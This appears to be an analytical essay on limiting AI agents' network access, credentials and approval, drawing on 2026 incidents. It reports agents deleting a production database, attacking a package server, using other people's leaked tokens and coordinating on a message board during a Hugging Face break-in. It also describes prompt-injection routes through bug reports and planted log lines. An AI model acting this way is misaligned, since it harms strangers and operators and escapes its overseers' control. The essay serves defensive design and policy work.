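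Following either rule can be difficult. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, argue that a single sandbox cannot break up the trifecta, because one legitimate step often needs all three ingredients. They propose splitting a task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. The coding agent could read the bug report and write its fix offline, then hand the fix to another stage to publish. This would stop a planted command from sending out the commit message, but a flaw hidden in the fix would still reach the public.

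### How Singapore's framework lists the factors

One of the most detailed government frameworks for organisations that use AI agents comes from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), cited here in its June update of the January original, does not rank these types of access. It sorts risk factors by whether they affect how bad a failure would be or how likely it is.

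| Factors affecting impact | Factors affecting likelihood |
|---|---|
| Domain and use | Level of autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | Task complexity |
| **Access to external systems** | **Access to external systems** |
| Scope of actions, including read or write | Provision or operation by an outside party |
| Reversibility of actions | System complexity |

Access to external systems is the only factor in both the impact and likelihood columns. IMDA's reasons resemble the trifecta. An agent that contacts outside services can leak data to them or disrupt them with too many requests, which raises the impact. Exposure to outside content makes prompt injection and cyberattacks more likely.

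IMDA gives the factors no weights and says the list is incomplete, so the double entry does not establish first place. One entry under impact could matter more than two entries elsewhere. "External systems" also includes a single outside service that the agent reaches through a fixed connector, which is far less access than the open internet. Credentials have no entry of their own. IMDA covers them under identity and permissions, where it recommends giving each agent the least access its task needs. It treats human approval as a safeguard for significant steps, such as irreversible actions.

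One company in the framework does rank its agent's work. Dayos, which automates office systems, scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Network access was not one of the criteria. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. This seems a sensible way to rank work done almost entirely inside a company's own systems, where the agent's access to the public internet hardly matters.

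### Four switches and five outcomes

A grid for the coding agent makes the comparison more exact. Suppose its operator has four switches:

- **Network** gives the agent open internet access.
- **Production credentials** let it change or delete the company's live database, over a private connection that works even when the internet is closed.
- **Private data** puts a copy of customer records in its project folder.
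- **No approval** lets it act without asking anyone.

With every switch off, the agent works offline on harmless files and asks for approval before each action. The grid marks the smallest set of switches that must be on for each outcome to be possible. For now, it assumes that the person approving actions blocks every harmful one, and that the agent never gains access beyond what its operator gave it.

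| Outcome | Network | Production credentials | Private data | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaked to an outsider | Needed | | Needed | Needed |
| Production database deleted | | Needed | | Needed |
| Harmful package published | Needed | | | Needed |
| Stranger deceived by email | Needed | | | Needed |
| User misled | | | | |

The agent does not need the company's credentials to publish a harmful package, because anyone can open an account on a public registry. It would need them only to tamper with a package the company already publishes. It can also open a free email account to write to a stranger, and it can mislead its user just by writing a false report.

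Write permission has no switch of its own because it is part of the production credentials. A read-only key would prevent the deletion, but if it let the agent read customer records, it could take the place of the private-data switch in the first row. Making a key read-only therefore does more to protect the database from damage than to protect customers' privacy.

Approval ranks first, because four of the five outcomes require the agent to act without it. Three outcomes need network access, one needs credentials and one needs private data. No weighting of the outcomes can put another switch above approval, because every outcome that needs any other switch also requires the agent to act without approval. Private data cannot outrank network access, because the outcome that needs private data also needs the network. Credentials could outrank both if the deletion were given enough weight, because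 it needs credentials but neither the network nor private data.

Approval ranks first among these controls only if the approver makes no mistakes, and approval fatigue makes that unlikely. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier rather than a person does most of the approving, is now the default on three of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic says this mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, so it makes a bad outcome less likely but still possible. Withholding a key or closing the network blocks that route to a bad outcome entirely, as long as the restriction holds.

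If approval is unreliable enough to leave out, network access leads credentials by three outcomes to one.

### How the ranking changes

That lead depends on which outcomes are in the grid, so counting them is weak evidence of which boundary matters most. A production key might also let the agent shut down a live service, alter customers' balances or send a payment to the wrong account. Adding those three outcomes puts credentials ahead by four to three. Adding spam, break-ins at other companies and vandalism on public wikis as well would reverse the result.

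Weighting the outcomes by how bad they are is better, but the weights also depend on circumstances. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a company assigns a weight of 12 to the deletion of its database, 5 to a data leak, 3 to a harmful package and 1 to a deceptive email. The misled user is left out because none of the switches affects that outcome. Network access then scores 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, and credentials score 12.

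Now suppose the company's hosting provider lets customers undo a deletion, so the company lowers that weight from 12 to 2. Or suppose the project folder contains no customer records, so there is no leak to count.

| Situation | Network access | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records in the folder, deletion permanent | 9 | 12 |
| Customer records in the folder, deletion reversible | 9 | 2 |
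| No customer records, deletion permanent | 4 | 12 |
| No customer records, deletion reversible | 4 | 2 |

The boundaries' order of importance changes when deletions become reversible, even though the agent, its task and its settings stay the same. An operator could therefore change which boundary matters most by paying for better backups.

The weights also depend on who chooses them. A programmer outside the company loses nothing when its database disappears but might install the harmful package, and so would rank network access first regardless of the company's backups. The disputed claim is about an agent's effect on the world, so harm to outsiders should count for a good deal. A company that assesses only its own losses will tend to underrate network access. But the company's customers also count, and they may depend heavily on the database.

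### Whether network access leads to the other switches

The best argument for putting network access first is that it can help an agent gain the other kinds of access. The grid treats an agent's access as fixed, but in 2026 online agents obtained accounts and credentials that nobody had given them. A skilled enough agent that starts with only a connection might find a leaked password, break into a server or trick an employee, and then delete the database. Credentials still matter in this argument, but a connection is one way to get them.

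The made-up weights show how likely this has to be. Take the case with customer records and permanent deletion, in which network access scores 9 and credentials score 12. If an online agent has a probability *p* of obtaining the production key, its connection is worth

9 + 12*p*

and this exceeds 12 only when *p* is greater than one in four. There is no good estimate of *p*, though one in four seems much too high for an agent fixing an ordinary bug. It could be reasonable for a very capable agent with a reason to look for the key and weak defences in its way.

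Credentials can also let an agent gain more access without using the internet. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design denies agents permission to read stored secrets, create tokens, run commands inside other programs' containers or edit the permission rules, because each gives a direct path to greater privileges. An agent with administrator rights over a company's cloud account might also be able to change the network rules and connect itself to the internet. If *q* is the probability that it can, credentials are worth 12 + 9*q*, and when *p* and *q* are equal, network access is never worth more than credentials.

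Earlier incidents suggest that *p* is usually larger than *q*, since an ordinary credential does little to open a closed network. But agents also find credentials in the files they can read. Network access is different because it lets agents reach systems that belong to strangers.

### Damage through internal access

The best counterexample to the claim that internet access matters most is an agent with powerful internal credentials, which can do great damage without the open internet. Some companies now give agents enough access to do such damage. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access has since become routine.

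The clearest documented deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the Cursor coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6. While trying to fix a problem in staging, the company's test environment, the agent deleted the production database. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request deleted both the database and the backups stored alongside it. The outage lasted 30 hours.

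Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to that account, the agent found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to call the company's public API. Nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

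Railway's API deleted the data immediately, whereas a person who deleted it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed this missing safeguard and the broad token more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway now also delays deletions through the API by 48 hours.

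Closing the network completely would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which had to reach Railway's public address, and this weakens the incident as a counterexample. But the agent needed only that one address, and an operator who wanted it to deploy software on Railway would have put the address on its allowlist anyway. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion without affecting the rest of the agent's work, as would requiring approval from a person who understood the request. The incident is strong evidence that credentials and reversibility can matter more than the difference between an allowlist and open access.

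An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 comes closer to purely internal damage. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system customers use, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer working with it had broader permissions than usual.

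Amazon disputes this account. It says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and it blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) rather than AI. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. If so, the case is a better example of the power of permissions, since the excess access would have been dangerous no matter who or what used it. Neither side says the open internet contributed to the outage. But the damage was limited, and the reports do not show that any customer data was lost.

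An attacker could also cause internal damage. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that reads its company's logs, the records programs keep of their activity. An attacker who controls one of those programs could plant a line in its log instructing the agent to delete something else on the same machines. Blocking outgoing traffic would keep the agent from sending secrets to the attacker, but it would not protect the programs the agent manages.

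Limits on write permission help here. Podala Narasimha proposes a rule, enforced by Kubernetes, that refuses any agent request to delete a running program or reduce its copies to zero. The agent cannot switch the rule off, so the rule still applies if the agent bypasses its assigned tools and contacts the control system directly. The paper does not measure how well the design works in practice.

Such a rule can miss harm that builds up from permitted actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planted log entry induces an agent to restart a service over and over. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service unavailable. The paper's monitor checks each action against the user's request and also counts how many actions the agent takes. It intervenes when a count exceeds the level that 95% of normal runs stay within. On the hardest of four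 sets of tests, the monitor reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. The four-switch grid cannot represent a limit on the number of actions, which could apply to database changes as well as to requests on the open internet.

These cases show that cutting off internet access does little to limit the damage an agent can do when its task already requires powerful access to a company's systems. They don't show that internal access usually has larger effects than internet access. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, and Amazon's outage was small. How much such an agent can destroy depends mainly on its credentials, which a company can limit to a test database or extend to everything it runs.

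### Which boundaries would have stopped the February exercise

Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 allows a direct comparison of several boundaries. A deceived employee pasted a prompt into Claude Code, and the prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. All the attempts used that one prompt, so the 96% rate is not an estimate of how often phishing works on Claude in general. It does show that the model's own judgement offered almost no protection against this attack.

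Claude models can resist planted instructions much better when the instructions don't come from the user. Anthropic reports that on a standard test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. These figures are not directly comparable with the result of the exercise, because Anthropic doesn't say which model it used there. But a large gap would still make sense, because Anthropic's defences check whether an action fits what the user wants, and in the exercise the request came from the user.

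Human approval has the same weakness if the deceived employee is the approver. The employee believed the task was routine and had little reason to refuse a step in it. Approval by someone else might have worked if that person had examined the right step. Making the agent read-only would not have helped, because it could steal the credentials without changing any files.

That leaves the two boundaries Anthropic recommends, egress controls and a limit on which files Claude can read, either of which would have been enough alone. The exercise matches the first row of the grid, with the credentials as the private data, and gives no reason to rank network access above access to the file.

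The two boundaries would differ against other attacks. Egress controls protect every file the agent can read, including secrets the operator has forgotten about, but an attacker may find a way through an approved address, as happened with Claude Cowork's allowlist. An agent cannot leak a credential it never receives, whichever addresses it can reach, but withholding the credential does not protect the customer records the agent needs for its work. Besides its allowlist, Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

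## Choosing how much network access to give

Which boundary matters most depends on the agent's task and data, so an operator has to choose network access case by case. The table shows what each level of access offers and who is harmed if the agent does something the setting should have prevented.

| Degree of access | Work it permits | What it prevents | Cost of running it | Who bears the harm if it fails |
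|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route out | Editing, testing and analysis with supplied files | All direct contact with outsiders | Someone has to bring in whatever is missing | Strangers the agent reaches through an unnoticed connection |
| Package mirror | The same, plus installing public software | Reading websites, posting, sending email | Running and repairing a server that is usually online itself | The operator, who owns the server, then strangers beyond it |
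| Allowlist | Using a few named services | Contact with all other addresses | Reviewing the list as tasks and services change | The user, whose files can leave through an approved address, and other people on the approved services |
| Read-only web | Research on any public site | Posting, buying and opening accounts on most sites | A service that fetches pages, and live monitoring | Owners of sites where a page request can change something |
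| Open access | Almost anything a person can do online | Nothing | Live monitoring, and staff who can stop the agent | Strangers |

Open network access takes little setup, but monitoring it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

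Wide network access benefits the operator and user, but much of the harm can fall on people who never agreed to it. An operator should therefore count a stranger's loss at least as heavily as its own. This makes open access hard to justify unless the agent has to change things on sites that nobody can name in advance.

### The order of the choices

The operator can start by listing what the agent has to read outside the sandbox and, separately, what it has to change there. The coding agent needs one bug report and a few libraries. It doesn't have to change anything outside, because a person can publish the fix. Tasks often need much less access than a product offers.

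For each item on the list, the operator asks whether a stored copy would do. A recent enough copy usually will for software packages, manuals and datasets. But some services called caches also pass requests on to the live internet, which a server that answers only from its own disk cannot do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a web cache that gave some research agents internet content under central controls. In May 2026, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, using access tokens that other people had left exposed online.

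A task that needs a live connection may need it for only one phase, such as setup in the cloud version of Codex. A research agent can read the web first and lose its connection before it receives any private files.

Next, the operator removes every credential that the remaining work does not need. Podala Narasimha recommends that sandboxes for running an agent's code hold no credentials and last for only one session. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package server, and agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with it. OpenAI has since removed that credential from new workloads. An online agent can still find other people's credentials, though. Before the main break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset.

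The operator then decides what to watch live and who can stop the agent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, roughly as long as Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI. With open access, alerts alone are too slow, so the operator also needs a check that can block an action before it runs.

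Finally, the operator sets a date for reviewing the decision and lists events that would prompt an earlier review, such as a new model, connector or kind of data. A new model deserves particular attention because UK AISI admits it was late to revisit its own judgement about internet access.

### A coding agent that needs public packages

For the coding agent, the best choice is usually to install packages during setup and then close the network. Most projects list their packages in a file, so the operator's system can install them before the agent starts. The developer pastes in the bug report and later publishes the fix. The agent receives no production credentials or customer records, and the operator deletes the sandbox afterwards.

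With this arrangement, the planted command in the bug report cannot send anything out. A malicious package could still run during setup, while the network is open, so that phase should expose as few secrets as possible.

Sometimes the agent will need a package nobody listed. An on-demand mirror would fetch it automatically, but OpenAI's agents used this kind of service to get online. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead would have the agent ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a read-only location.

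How practical this is depends on the number of requests. Suppose a team runs 200 tasks a week, one in 20 needs an unlisted package, and each request takes a person three minutes to check:

200 × 0.05 × 3 = 30 minutes a week

Most teams could spare that much time. If half the tasks needed an unlisted package, the checks would take five hours a week, and people would probably start approving requests without reading them. An on-demand mirror would then be reasonable for a model with its normal safeguards, provided the mirror accepts only requests for packages and the operator keeps it separate from other internal systems.

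An operator running a hacking test with the safeguards off should use only stored packages, no matter how many requests there are. Keirstead says high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

The recommendation would also change if the agent had to test its fix against a live outside service. The operator could then allow connections only to that service's address and supply a key that works only on test data. If the service offered no such key, a person should run the final test.

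### A research assistant that reads arbitrary websites

Suppose a charity wants to know which English towns have closed a public swimming pool since 2020. The evidence is scattered across council minutes, local newspapers and swimming clubs' websites. Nobody can put all these sites on an allowlist beforehand, and a stored search index may lack the smaller sites or hold old versions of their pages.

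The charity should give the assistant read-only web access through a separate fetching service that cannot fill in forms or log in. Code the assistant runs should have no network connection of its own. The session should contain no private files, credentials or email connector, so that an attacker who plants an instruction can steal little. The service should limit how many requests it sends to any one site and identify itself so that the site's owner can block it.

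Podala Narasimha recommends a proxy that inspects traffic, along with human approval, when a sandbox needs internet access. The fetching service can inspect the traffic. One approval at the start makes more sense here than one for every page, which could cause approval fatigue.

This arrangement protects the charity better than it protects website owners. OpenAI's agents wrote to DseWiki even though they had read-only access, and this assistant could make unwanted edits to a similar site. The request limit would prevent thousands of edits but might let a few through, so the service should stop the session and alert someone when it detects a burst of requests to one site. A planted page could also put a false closure in the final report, so the charity should check the sources for any town it plans to name publicly.

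The charity should use a stored collection of pages and close the live connection if the collection covers enough of the sites and the charity can accept pages that are a few months old. It should do the same if tests show that the model often does things it isn't allowed to do.

If the charity wanted to compare the closures with its members' medical records, the private data would call for two sessions. An offline session could turn the records into general search questions, and a person would check that the questions identified nobody. A second session would then use the questions to search online, without access to the records.

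The assistant might also need to submit information requests through councils' websites. A person should then approve each submission or send it themselves. There would be far fewer submissions than page views, so the person is more likely to check each one carefully.

### What institutions changed after the summer of 2026

The organisations behind the main incidents have all tightened network access, while still allowing exceptions. UK AISI now says that internet access in its tests must be "actively justified rather than a default". It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and it promised to add them to its cyber ranges and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated 1 October 2026, reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how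 it designs tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI can now resume most of its evaluations.

Anthropic follows a set of rules for cyber evaluations and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same rules. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the interface that serves the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Each prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. A monitor receives this information and watches the model's reasoning, actions and traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

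When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is a useful addition to UK AISI's rule, because a test can have a good reason to be online and still be impossible to stop in time. Anthropic's rules do not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards.

OpenAI gives the most detail about the network itself. It is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations. High-risk workloads cannot reach the internet directly or through another service, although they can use a cached web service for specific workflows. Other research may be allowed to fetch live pages through that service, case by case. High-risk work has two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure should not open a route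 out. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. The cached web service probably needs the closest checking, given what agents did through the web cache in May.

Most of this information comes from the organisations themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for more outside scrutiny by independent evaluators who have employee-like access to developers' systems, work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. The early examples were small. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

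The European Commission is still deciding what to do. In October, its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

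The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but legal experts question whether it applies to the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the exemption does cover them, the Act may offer little protection to a stranger whose server an agent attacks during a test, even though the attack would do the same damage if a customer were running the agent.

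In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to develop shared practices with developers rather than impose requirements on them. These practices could later inform formal standards.

### The case against tight limits

Tight limits can make agents less useful and slow down research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and reviewed its research workloads one by one. A significant number were still on hold in mid-August. The delays also allowed for better monitoring and more evidence about the models' behaviour, so they do not show how much network isolation alone slows research. Podala Narasimha's design for isolating agents also has no measurements of its overhead.

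For everyday work, an agent with restricted network access keeps much of its usefulness. With no access at all, it can still edit and analyse the material it already has. A package mirror supplies most of what a programmer's agent needs, an allowlist adds known services, and read-only access is enough for most research. None of these settings lets an agent book a room through a small hotel's website that isn't on the allowlist, so the user has to make the booking or allow the site.

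Another objection is that a closed network makes safety tests unrealistic. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. If a test on a closed network makes a dangerous model look weak, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards, which could harm the public. This is a serious argument for running some tests online, but it doesn't justify open access in every test. UK AISI's agents were given the connection so they could download tools, which they could mostly have got through a mirror or an allowlist. Stored or read-only web pages could give an agent much of the information an attacker would look up.

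Those settings cannot show how an agent would treat real people and live services. A simulated internet can help, although models sometimes recognise that it is simulated. A test that needs the real internet should have to meet Anthropic's condition that testers can detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

A test with open internet access can still be unrealistic in other ways. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its Codex product could cut models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original level. A test without those safeguards may measure a model's capabilities well but poorly predict how a customer's agent will behave.

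Closing the network can also make a task impossible, which may push an agent to look for a way out. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which required files on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. After a long attempt to solve it, the agent tried to attack the package server to get online. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. This note was the first post on the agents' original message board, which they had to replace before the Hugging Face break-in.

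The cybersecurity test behind that break-in had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of the 198 may have had no known solution, and others may have been very hard, so wider network access might not have given the agents a legitimate way to finish.

A mirror helps when a package is missing, and an allowlist that included Google Drive might have made the spreadsheet task possible. Copying the files into the sandbox would also have made it possible, without opening a route out of the sandbox. Wider access did not help with the protein file. On 13 May, an agent that needed the same file had internet access through the web cache. It searched for the file without success, then tried to get it from Hugging Face with someone else's token.

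An agent needs an acceptable way to give up, whatever its network setting. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An operator can also tell the agent to report a missing file and stop, then supply the file if the work is worth finishing.
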